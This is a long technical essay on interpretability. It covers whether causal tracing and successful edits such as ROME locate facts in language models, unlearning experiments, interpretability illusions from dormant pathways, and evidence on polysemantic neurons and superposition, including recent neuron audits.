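For facts, the best-known way to find where interference matters is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and two co-authors introduced in 2022. It takes three runs of the model. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the first run is on "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The third run repeats the second, but the researcher copies in some values from the first, such as the MLP outputs at one token over a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores, so a recovery to 0.462 would give an effect of one half. Repeating the third run for each token and layer gives a map of where information about the fact passes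 through the model.

Meng and his co-authors used averages of these maps to choose a layer for their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing). Let W be the matrix whose columns are the output vectors of the neurons in that layer, and let k be the list of those neurons' activations on the last token of the subject. ROME first finds an output for the layer, v*, that would lead the model to the new answer. It then replaces W with

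W′ = W + abᵀ, where a = v* − Wk and b · k = 1

For the subject, the layer now outputs v*. For any other list of activations, h, its output changes by (b · h)a, and ROME sets b to keep these changes small on ordinary text. The edit adds the vector a, multiplied by the neuron's entry in b, to each neuron's output vector. ROME is therefore local to a layer but not to a few neurons. According to a paper from October 2026, this family of methods still uses tracing, either to find the layer or to justify a fixed choice of it (*EngramEdit*, 2026).

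If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and editing works by overwriting what is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. They used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They gave each edit a rewrite score, the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, and compared it with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

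The tracing effect had almost no relation to the edit scores. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation was −0.13, which is slightly in the wrong direction, and at most layers it was close to zero. The edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation to explain, and much of it probably came from the last layer. Scores this close to the maximum could hide a real relation. But they also mean that a successful edit can't show where a fact is, because editing works at almost every layer.

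Hase and colleagues also tested conditions in which a relation might be more likely to appear. They used MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style update over several layers, and fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five, and they varied the task, for example by erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task imitated tracing itself, with the model learning to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. The main result also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, for scores on paraphrases and similar subjects, and for a localization method that zeroes activations instead of restoring them.

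Their explanation is that each layer adds to a running sum, the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that tracing is useless, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. They think tracing and editing answer different questions. Their experiments covered whole MLP layers in two models of up to six billion weights, so they don't show whether tracing individual neurons would do better.

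Tracing effects and editing success do sometimes agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them across the layers of two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. These results don't conflict with the −0.13 in GPT-J, which comes from comparing facts at a single layer. But the tracing results alone would not have shown which model's editing success they matched. Two other localization methods wouldn't have helped, since they agreed closely with tracing in both models.

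### A test with a known location

Removing knowledge raises the same problem. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether removal depends on changing particular weights. They found that changing randomly selected regions worked equally well, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field.

All of these studies compare one method with another, because nobody knows the true location of a fact in an ordinary model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained two open models, of one billion and seven billion weights, on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, and let that group's details change only those weights. They then tried to remove three groups' details with existing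 methods and checked which weights those methods had changed.

Their precision score is the probability that a weight from the right set ranks above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a comparison method, scoring 0.915, that Boglioni and colleagues had restricted to the right weights. This is the most direct counterexample to the inference, because the edit worked as intended while barely favouring the weights where training had put the behaviour.

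The edit's location did affect how well the removal lasted. Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models further on other people's details, then asked for the deleted ones, with 200 attempts. Fewer email addresses came back when the edit had targeted the right weights, but for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO held up equally well. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests why location could matter. An edit may block only the step that turns a fact into an answer, leaving the fact in the model's internal state for someone to extract in another way. The paper therefore proposes editing the layers that look the fact up.

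So location may affect how durable an edit is even when it has little effect on whether the edit works at first. But the setting is artificial, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's details over random individual weights, and ordinary training may arrange knowledge quite differently.

### The best edit at a random place

Wang and Veitch argue that a fair test of a location in a model should use the best possible edit there. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They edited attention heads, the units in an attention block that each bring in information from other tokens. The model has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

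Wang and Veitch began with an existing method, inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each attention head, a small classifier that distinguishes truthful answers from false ones using only that head's output. It then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a vector to each one's output. The vector points from the head's average output for false answers towards its average output for truthful ones. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16. Editing the chosen heads produced much better combined scores for truthfulness and informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

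That is weaker evidence for localization than it looks, even with a control group, because the same measurements both selected the heads and supplied the vectors. If a head's probe is poor, its vector may be mostly noise, and the edit could fail because of the vector even if the head would have been a good place to intervene.

To remove this problem, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each place. They paired truthful answers with false ones and trained the edit using IPO, a method for making a model prefer one answer to another. If o is the combined output of all the heads in a layer, and W is the matrix that carries this output into the residual stream, the edit adds

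(a · o) × Wb

Both a and b are learned during training. The vector b determines what the edit adds, and the search keeps b at zero outside the selected heads. The number a · o determines how strongly the edit acts in a given context. When Wang and Veitch allowed edits at every head, they got a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness. They call this aligning the full model, although the edits change only the matrices that carry the heads' output.

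The best edit at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as the full-model result. In many cases, the best edit at 16 random heads did too, even though these same random sets had seemed so ineffective before. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of them matched the full-model result, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If that proportion held throughout the model, about 200 heads could each be mistaken for the location of truthfulness.

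The single-head edits weren't fully confined to one head, because only b is restricted to the chosen head. The vector a can draw on all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit's strength depends on 4,096 numbers, even though the edit is applied through only 128. An edit that also had to read from a single head might do worse. The heads with accurate probes also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than the text it writes. Wang and Veitch accept that these heads may be somehow connected to what the model "knows", but they don't consider the evidence rigorous.

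A defender of localization could object that this much optimization can force a behaviour through almost any part of a model, and that the simpler edit was the better test because it relied more on what each head already represented. This objection has some merit, but it also implies that if a strong enough edit works at many places, its success at one of them reveals little about that place.

The random-neuron baseline of Dai and colleagues has the same gap, because they applied one fixed formula to every neuron instead of finding the best edit for the random ones. For an optimized editor such as Pan's, the informative comparison would be its success rate when restricted to random neurons.

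### Edits that open a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues describe one way an intervention can succeed at a place the model does not normally use. They studied activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Some versions copy only the part of the activations along one direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons.

In the tiny network, one direction weights the first two units equally and leaves out the third. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) on an input of 5 and (1, 0, 1) on an input of 1. Copying the value along this direction from the second run into the first subtracts 2 from each of the first two units, so the hidden values become (3, −2, 5). The output is then 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1, the same as for an input of 1, even though the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still holds 5.

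This works by combining two units. One varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, could affect the output but never varies. MLP blocks can contain many units of the first kind. In GPT-2 Small, each block's 3,072 neurons feed a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on the block's output.

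Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small with sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John visit a store, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it, "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. They used an optimizer to search that block for a direction that would switch the answer to "John", and did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

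| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, minus the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that has no influence on its own, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect did not come from what the block had learned in training.

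Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to ROME. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does almost the same thing as an intervention along one direction. Without the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore work by opening a new pathway through a layer, whether or not that layer stored the fact, which would explain the results of Hase and colleagues. It is a mistake to treat the edit's success as evidence of storage. Makelov and colleagues don't regard the new pathway as a fault in the edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

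Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their best argument uses the same tiny network. Everybody agrees that the third unit carries the signal, but it fails the test too. Part of its direction has no influence of its own on the output, because along that part a change in the third unit cancels a change in the second. Without that part, a patch that should lower the output from 5 to 1 lowers it only to 4.2. A correct explanation can therefore fail the test.

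Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The direction in the MLP block changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that several components usually share such a signal, so three with this much effect would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each search in the experiments on facts used only one pair of facts. A direction found this way may only produce one particular answer, so they want to see it work on facts outside the search.

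The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of Makelov, Lange and colleagues' paper (2024). Wu and colleagues also found in their own experiments that the MLP blocks carry hardly any information about the position of the names. They are right that removing the ineffective part of a direction is not a decisive test. But a successful intervention still doesn't show where a behaviour is located, because the tiny network gives the desired output even when the patch leaves the network's usual signal untouched.

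### What would make an edit better evidence

The first control is to edit randomly chosen sites for comparison. The comparison edit should use as many neurons, have as much freedom to adjust them, and be optimized for as long. The random neurons should also be about as active on the prompt as the chosen ones. If editing the chosen site still works better, the experimenter can rule out the possibility that any site would have done. This control changed the conclusion in Wang and Veitch's experiment.

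Predicting an edit's effects beforehand also guards against chance findings, because a large model offers so many neurons and prompts to try that a long enough search will turn up an edit with a plausible explanation. A written prediction should cover what the edit will leave unchanged as well as what it will change. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which studies AI agents, edits confined to a band of layers that appeared to cause the behaviour worked better in a Qwen model, while more widely spread edits worked better in a Gemma model. The researchers proposed a rule to explain the difference and wrote it down as a procedure for predicting the result in any new model. They also predicted that editing three layers would be enough in Qwen, and reported that this prediction failed.

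Tests of necessity and sufficiency address the dormant pathway more directly. To test necessity, a researcher switches the site off and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The second unit of the tiny network fails this test because it is already at zero. To test sufficiency, the researcher copies the site's activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, and checks whether the behaviour appears. Copying the second unit alone does nothing, because its value is zero in every normal run. Together, the tests rule out sites that affect the behaviour only when an editor forces them into an unusual state.

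These tests can also reject a site that matters. Each of the six "an" neurons that Shilov and colleagues found would fail the necessity test on its own, so the tests have to cover groups as well as single neurons. An edit meant only to change an answer doesn't need a necessary site. But as Wang and Veitch point out, monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads requires those heads to be necessary, because otherwise the behaviour could change without any sign of it in them.

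A researcher can also apply the edit at several strengths and see whether the behaviour changes in step. This check is weaker but easy to run. In the Dublin example from the first section, the answer's probability rose each time the neuron's activation did. A steady rise like this makes it unlikely that one extreme setting disrupted the model and produced the wanted answer by accident. It doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, though. In the tiny network, the output rises by 2 for every 1 that an editor adds to the second unit's activation. The strengths therefore need to stay within the range that the neuron reaches on ordinary text, which for that unit is only zero.

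## Does a single neuron have one meaning?

Editing a neuron to change one behaviour can disrupt another, because the same neuron may matter for both. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier from Google, one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Switching it off to stop the network recognizing cars could also have damaged its recognition of cats. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic.

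For years, many researchers considered such neurons typical. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic reported that neurons in current language models are much easier to describe than most of the field had believed. Their evidence is good for cases where neurons fire strongly but thinner for weak firings, which an edit to the weights also affects.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

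Researchers call a neuron "polysemantic" when they observe it activating for several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis about the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. The two activations are coordinates on a plane, and the concepts sit at the corners of a regular pentagon centred on zero. "Apple" is the pair (1, 0), and its neighbours "dog" and "heart" are (0.31, 0.95) and (0.31, −0.95). To check for a concept, the network takes the dot product of the current activations with that concept's pair. When only "apple" is present, the check for "apple" gives 1 and the checks for its neighbours give 0.31, which is low enough for a threshold to remove. But when "dog" and "heart" are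 both present, the activations add up to (0.62, 0). The check for "apple" then gives 0.62 even though "apple" is absent, and the checks for "dog" and "heart" give only 0.19. The scheme therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together.

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since five concepts can't each have their own neuron when there are only two. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, might represent cats as (1, 1) and cars as (1, −1). The first neuron responds equally to both because the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. This isn't superposition, because there are only as many concepts as neurons and the concepts don't overlap (the dot product of their pairs is zero).

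Arithmetic can have the same effect. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, and a neuron that tracks x + y will fire when either number is large. In other cases, the neuron may respond to a single thing that the researcher hasn't recognized. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

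Superposition may also be common in one part of a transformer and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects to find it only in the residual stream, which has to compress more. In GPT-2 Small, 36,864 neurons all write to the same 768 numbers. Linsefors argues that if the neurons were in superposition too, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a method that splits MLP weights into subcomponents and finds fewer live subcomponents than neurons. None of this measures superposition among neurons directly, but it is a reason not to infer it from superposition in the residual stream.

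### Why an edit changes both roles

If an editor adds a vector δ to a neuron's output vector, the neuron adds an extra aδ to the residual stream, where a is its activation. If the activation is 1 for text about cats and also for text about cars, any δ that changes what the model writes about cats is also added in full when the text is about cars. Later layers may use δ differently in each case, but the editor can't choose a δ that is added only for cats, because the neuron has just one output vector.

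Editing two neurons together can solve this problem. In the example without superposition, the editor can split the change between them:

| Topic | First neuron's activation | Second neuron's activation | Effect of adding δ to the first output vector | Effect of adding δ/2 to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 1 | δ | δ |
| Cars | 1 | −1 | δ | 0 |

The two halves add up for cats and cancel for cars.

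With superposition, an editor can't cancel all the side effects. In the pentagon example, the editor can choose how much to change each of the two neurons. That is enough to produce the full change for "apple" and no change for one other concept, but the remaining three will also change. With thousands of neurons, the editor would have far more freedom and the side effects could be much smaller, but in general some will remain whenever there are more concepts than neurons. Polysemantic neurons are therefore mainly a problem for someone who edits neurons one at a time, while superposition would also limit someone who could rewrite a whole layer.

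### The case against neurons

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* states the older view that individual neurons have no consistent relationship to what the network does. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that if neurons have tangled roles, nobody can explain a network by breaking it into pieces that make sense separately.

Attempts to label neurons supported this view. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%, and according to Cammarata this was by the team's most generous measure. That year, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a rubric with a maximum score of 14. The median neuron scored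 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron in that model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Even a convincing explanation of a neuron could be wrong. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and co-authors found that explanations of neurons in BERT changed with the dataset. A neuron might seem to respond to one pattern in encyclopedia articles and to a different one in a collection of questions. Shone and Dunlap list this among the observations that led researchers away from neurons. This is a particular problem for people who edit neurons, because they need to know what a neuron does on text they haven't looked at.

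Later studies compared neurons with other ways of dividing up a layer, mostly in image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. By two measures, the most important components explained what the network does more completely than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to understand. Relatively few components accounted for much of the variation in activations. These results are evidence that AlexNet spreads its patterns over many neurons. They aren't evidence that it uses superposition, because a layer can't have more principal components than neurons.

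Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested human understanding on a larger scale in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, collecting 16,835 responses from 481 participants. They chose 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting ones, then picked which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The choice is easy if the unit responds to one recognizable pattern, but if it responds to a mixture, accuracy should fall towards the 50% expected from guessing.

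Some participants saw images for neurons, and others saw images for learned directions. To find each direction, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated a neuron most and split the whole layer's activations on those images into ten patterns that add together. They used the pattern that was most often the strongest. Participants did better with the learned directions in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

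The researchers also measured how closely a learned direction, d, lines up with a single neuron:

H = (√p − |d|₁ / |d|₂) / (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of neurons in the layer, |d|₁ is the sum of the direction's entries (none of which is negative), and |d|₂ is its length. A direction that uses one neuron scores 1, and a direction that uses all of them equally scores 0. In a layer of four neurons, a direction that uses two of them equally scores 0.59. The directions in ResNet50 lined up less well with neurons than those in VGG16, which Colin and colleagues interpret as greater superposition. However, each dictionary had only ten directions, far fewer than the number of neurons in a layer. As in the example of cats and cars, a low score can mean that the concepts are spread over several neurons, even if there are no more concepts than neurons.

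These studies give good reasons to prefer learned directions when explaining older image classifiers to people. They are weaker evidence about language models, whose hidden layers work differently. Colin and colleagues tested only the images that activated each unit most, so their results do not show what either kind of unit does when it is weakly active.

### Cammarata's estimate

Researchers' opinion of neurons had begun to change before Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, for example, Arora and colleagues reported that neurons were as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata went further and re-examined the original evidence for tangled neurons, including evidence he had helped produce.

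He retrained InceptionV1 with later design changes meant to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. In the retrained network, which had the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. If unrelated concepts shared neurons because there were too few, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several specialized neurons.

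Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that first led him and Chris Olah to propose superposition in 2019. It appeared to spread information about cars across neurons that detect dogs, so that later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron uses that combination. This removes the best-known example of superposition, but it doesn't show that superposition never happens.

His main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, and they describe "neuron poles." A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in a gated neuron can be positive in some contexts and negative in others. He estimates that about 90% of poles mainly do one job, though many also have minor jobs related to it. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4%.

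This makes the 90% figure less reassuring for anyone editing neurons. A neuron with one main function at each pole still has two functions, and rewriting its output vector changes both. If the 90% of poles with one main function were distributed at random, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main function at each pole.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This could reasonably count as one job or several. Cammarata doesn't think the count matters much, and considers it more important to know why one neuron detects all of these things.

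If a neuron's jobs are related, an editor seems to have some idea of where to look for side effects, whereas an arbitrary mixture would give no clue. But related jobs aren't easier to separate. An edit to the neuron's output vector affects both "diy" and "do it yourself", even if the editor meant to change only one.

Weak activations also make the count harder. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. He says that including weak activations mostly adds related things like these. By his count, about 97% of the neurons in his small samples don't respond to arbitrary mixtures of things when he considers only strong activations. Tools can also make a neuron appear to have extra functions. One tool reported unrelated functions for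 the Titanic neuron because it examined only earlier text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

These are one researcher's estimates, and he presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### Goodfire's measurements

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Another block, the shared expert, processes every token.

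For each token, the ablation test described earlier kept only the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%), which raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 2.9%. This result supports describing a neuron mainly by its strong activations, because the weak ones seem to contribute little to the model's predictions on average.

The test left the shared expert untouched, so the headline figure of 7.8% applies only to the experts that the router chose. When inneratom-ai also counted the shared expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12%, still a small share, for the same rise in loss.

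A 2.9% rise in loss may also matter more than it sounds. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, which often raise the loss only slightly but leave a model predicting as badly as one trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. The damage from Goodfire's ablation is probably much smaller. If training a model with ten times as much computing power lowered its loss by 10%, a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to losing a little under half of the computing power used in training. The model would still be useful, but the weak activations would clearly have been contributing to its predictions.

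To decide whether a neuron has one role, Tigges and colleagues looked at the topics of the passages that activate it and traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. Others had a few, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

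This definition is more useful to an editor than a list of topics because it accounts for how the model uses the neuron's output. But whether a mode counts as unimportant depends on how often it occurs in the sample and how much it affects the model there. If someone edits the Colorado neuron, a rare effect on text about tornadoes will hardly change the average, but it could matter a great deal to a weather service.

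The researchers then tested whether their written descriptions predict when a neuron fires. A judge model using the descriptions was 95% accurate in comparisons with random text. A judge given only the description that a neuron responds to Colorado can reject a recipe or computer code, but passages about Utah would be a harder test.

Accuracy in a test like this is also a poor guide to the share of false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time about passages of either kind. In 100,000 passages, it would pick out 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron and 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be correct. An editor could still use the description to look for examples of the edit's effects, but would have to run the model on the passages to find out which ones the edit affects.

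The simulation test is closer to predicting an edit. In that test, values guessed from a neuron's description reversed 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the test could reverse at most 0.08 of that increase, a score of 73% would mean recovering about 0.058. The score excludes damage that the test could not reverse, and it covers only strong activations.

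Tigges and colleagues also used descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive evidence that the descriptions identify a real trigger, but they may miss others. A description of the Colorado neuron could pass this test without mentioning tornadoes.

According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, the negative extreme. They find that stronger activations are also easier to describe, but accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

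The router may account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked selective mainly when tested on tokens routed to them. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, whose router depends much less on which token it receives. Routing can still help with editing, because a neuron in one expert has no effect on tokens sent elsewhere. But an edit in an early layer changes the vector that later routers use, so it could send some tokens to different experts.

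### What the neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap studied polysemantic neurons by examining what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is often simpler to describe than what makes it fire. Their "John" neuron, for example, fires on questions about a Gospel and about a password-cracking program, but it promotes the same name in both cases.

Multiplying a neuron's output vector, v, by a word's vector, e, shows only its direct effect on that word's score. To include the effect of later layers, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced in July. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when each number in an earlier layer changes slightly. Averaging these tables over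 many positions in text gives a matrix J for each layer, so the lens replaces e · v with

e · (Jv)

Ranking words by this score gives an estimate of what the neuron makes the model more likely to express.

With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Turning up a neuron to steer a model should therefore rarely push it towards two unrelated things at the same time. The result also makes it less likely that neurons routinely store arbitrary combinations of concepts.

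But the 1% figure doesn't count neurons that fire in unrelated contexts and add the same concept in each. The "John" neuron fits Shone and Dunlap's finding but would still cause trouble for an editor, because switching it off to change the answer about the Gospel would also make "John" less likely in the answer about the password program. Their measure shows whether the change has a clear meaning, but the editor also needs to know everywhere the change will occur.

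They also tested an older objection that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, which would force an editor to interpret each layer separately. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. An editor can therefore often compare what neurons in different layers add. The edits may still differ in the strength of their effects, because less processing follows the later layers.

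The J-lens uses one average matrix for each layer, so it can miss effects that depend on context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to the average. They developed a version that groups similar activations, calculates a matrix for each group, and gives little weight to groups with poor results. The lens also describes vectors in terms of words, so a neuron's meaning may be harder to recognize if it contributes to something without an obvious word, such as keeping track of a position in a list.

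### The critics' response

MIT Technology Review published its report on Cammarata's essay in October, before the November studies. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told the magazine that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Calling it a hunch was fair at the time, but is less so now that Goodfire has published experiments. His other criticism still applies, since describing each neuron doesn't explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

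Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, because a researcher could label every neuron correctly and still not know how the model solves a particular problem. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, so even a complete set of labels would leave a lot to explain. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

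A more specific objection concerns the texts Goodfire used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that descriptions should help predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because those are where a model is most likely to do something unexpected. He or she suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, malicious prompts, and tokens known to make models behave strangely. Bolukbasi et al. raised the same concern about BERT. High scores on one collection of text can't rule out this problem, even if they are much better than in 2023.

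Researchers can also find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares some interpretability results to a brain-imaging study that appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. It points out that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A neuron's description should therefore beat a baseline, such as a description written the same way for a random combination of neurons. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines when they studied neurons' roles. Their descriptions also have the advantage that people can test them by writing new text and checking whether the neuron fires.

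### What a description predicts about an edit

If a description is accurate about both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds, an editor can usually predict which way a change will push the model when the neuron fires strongly. Shone and Dunlap tested this by choosing neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most strongly, and their J-lens readings. Steering models with these neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods and needed no labelled examples. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. This suggests that descriptions are a better guide to what a neuron can add than to every input on which it will fire.

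A description is much less useful for predicting how large the effect will be. Other neurons may make up for a missing one, as happened with the "an" neurons, or many neurons may contribute to the same fact. Tigges and colleagues' 73% is the nearest figure for predicting a neuron's effect, but it concerns restoring what an ablated neuron had done. Replacing a neuron's output vector with a new one can affect the model in ways that don't follow from the neuron's old role.

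Weak activations may matter more after this kind of edit. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on 1% of tokens and 0.2 on another 50%. If an editor adds δ to its output vector, the neuron's contribution changes by 4δ on the first group and 0.2δ on the second. Each weak change is small, but over the whole text they add up to two and a half times as much as the strong ones. If δ is small, most of the weak changes will probably make no difference. But Dai and colleagues added eight times the new answer's vector, and with an update that large, even a weak activation could alter a close choice between two words.

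An editor can measure the edit's effect on available text without using the description. Running the original model on that text gives the neuron's activation, a, at every token, and therefore the exact change, aδ, that the edit will first make there. Running the edited model then shows how that change affects the later layers. The description is needed to predict the edit's effect on text that nobody has tried, and a 95% score against random passages is weak evidence that those predictions will be right. A more useful test would use passages that are close to the description but shouldn't activate the neuron, along with unusual prompts that might activate it for some other reason.

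## What can a local edit do when knowledge is spread over many neurons?

A neuron's description is a poor predictor of how much effect editing the neuron will have, largely because other neurons contribute to the same answer. When many neurons carry a fact or concept together, researchers call it a distributed representation. Arora and colleagues credit Smolensky (1986) with the point that a network's high-level concepts need not correspond to individual neurons.

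When a fact is spread over many neurons, a local edit can often still change the model's answer by outweighing the neurons that support the original one. Removing the fact is much harder, and it may take so many changes that the edit damages the model's knowledge of other facts.

### Ten neurons behind one answer

Suppose a model scores the right answer 2.0 higher than the next-best answer. Ten neurons each add 0.3 to this lead, and the rest of the model subtracts 1.0. Each of the ten also helps with five other facts.

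| Neurons removed | Lead | Lead if later layers restore half of each loss | Other facts disturbed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
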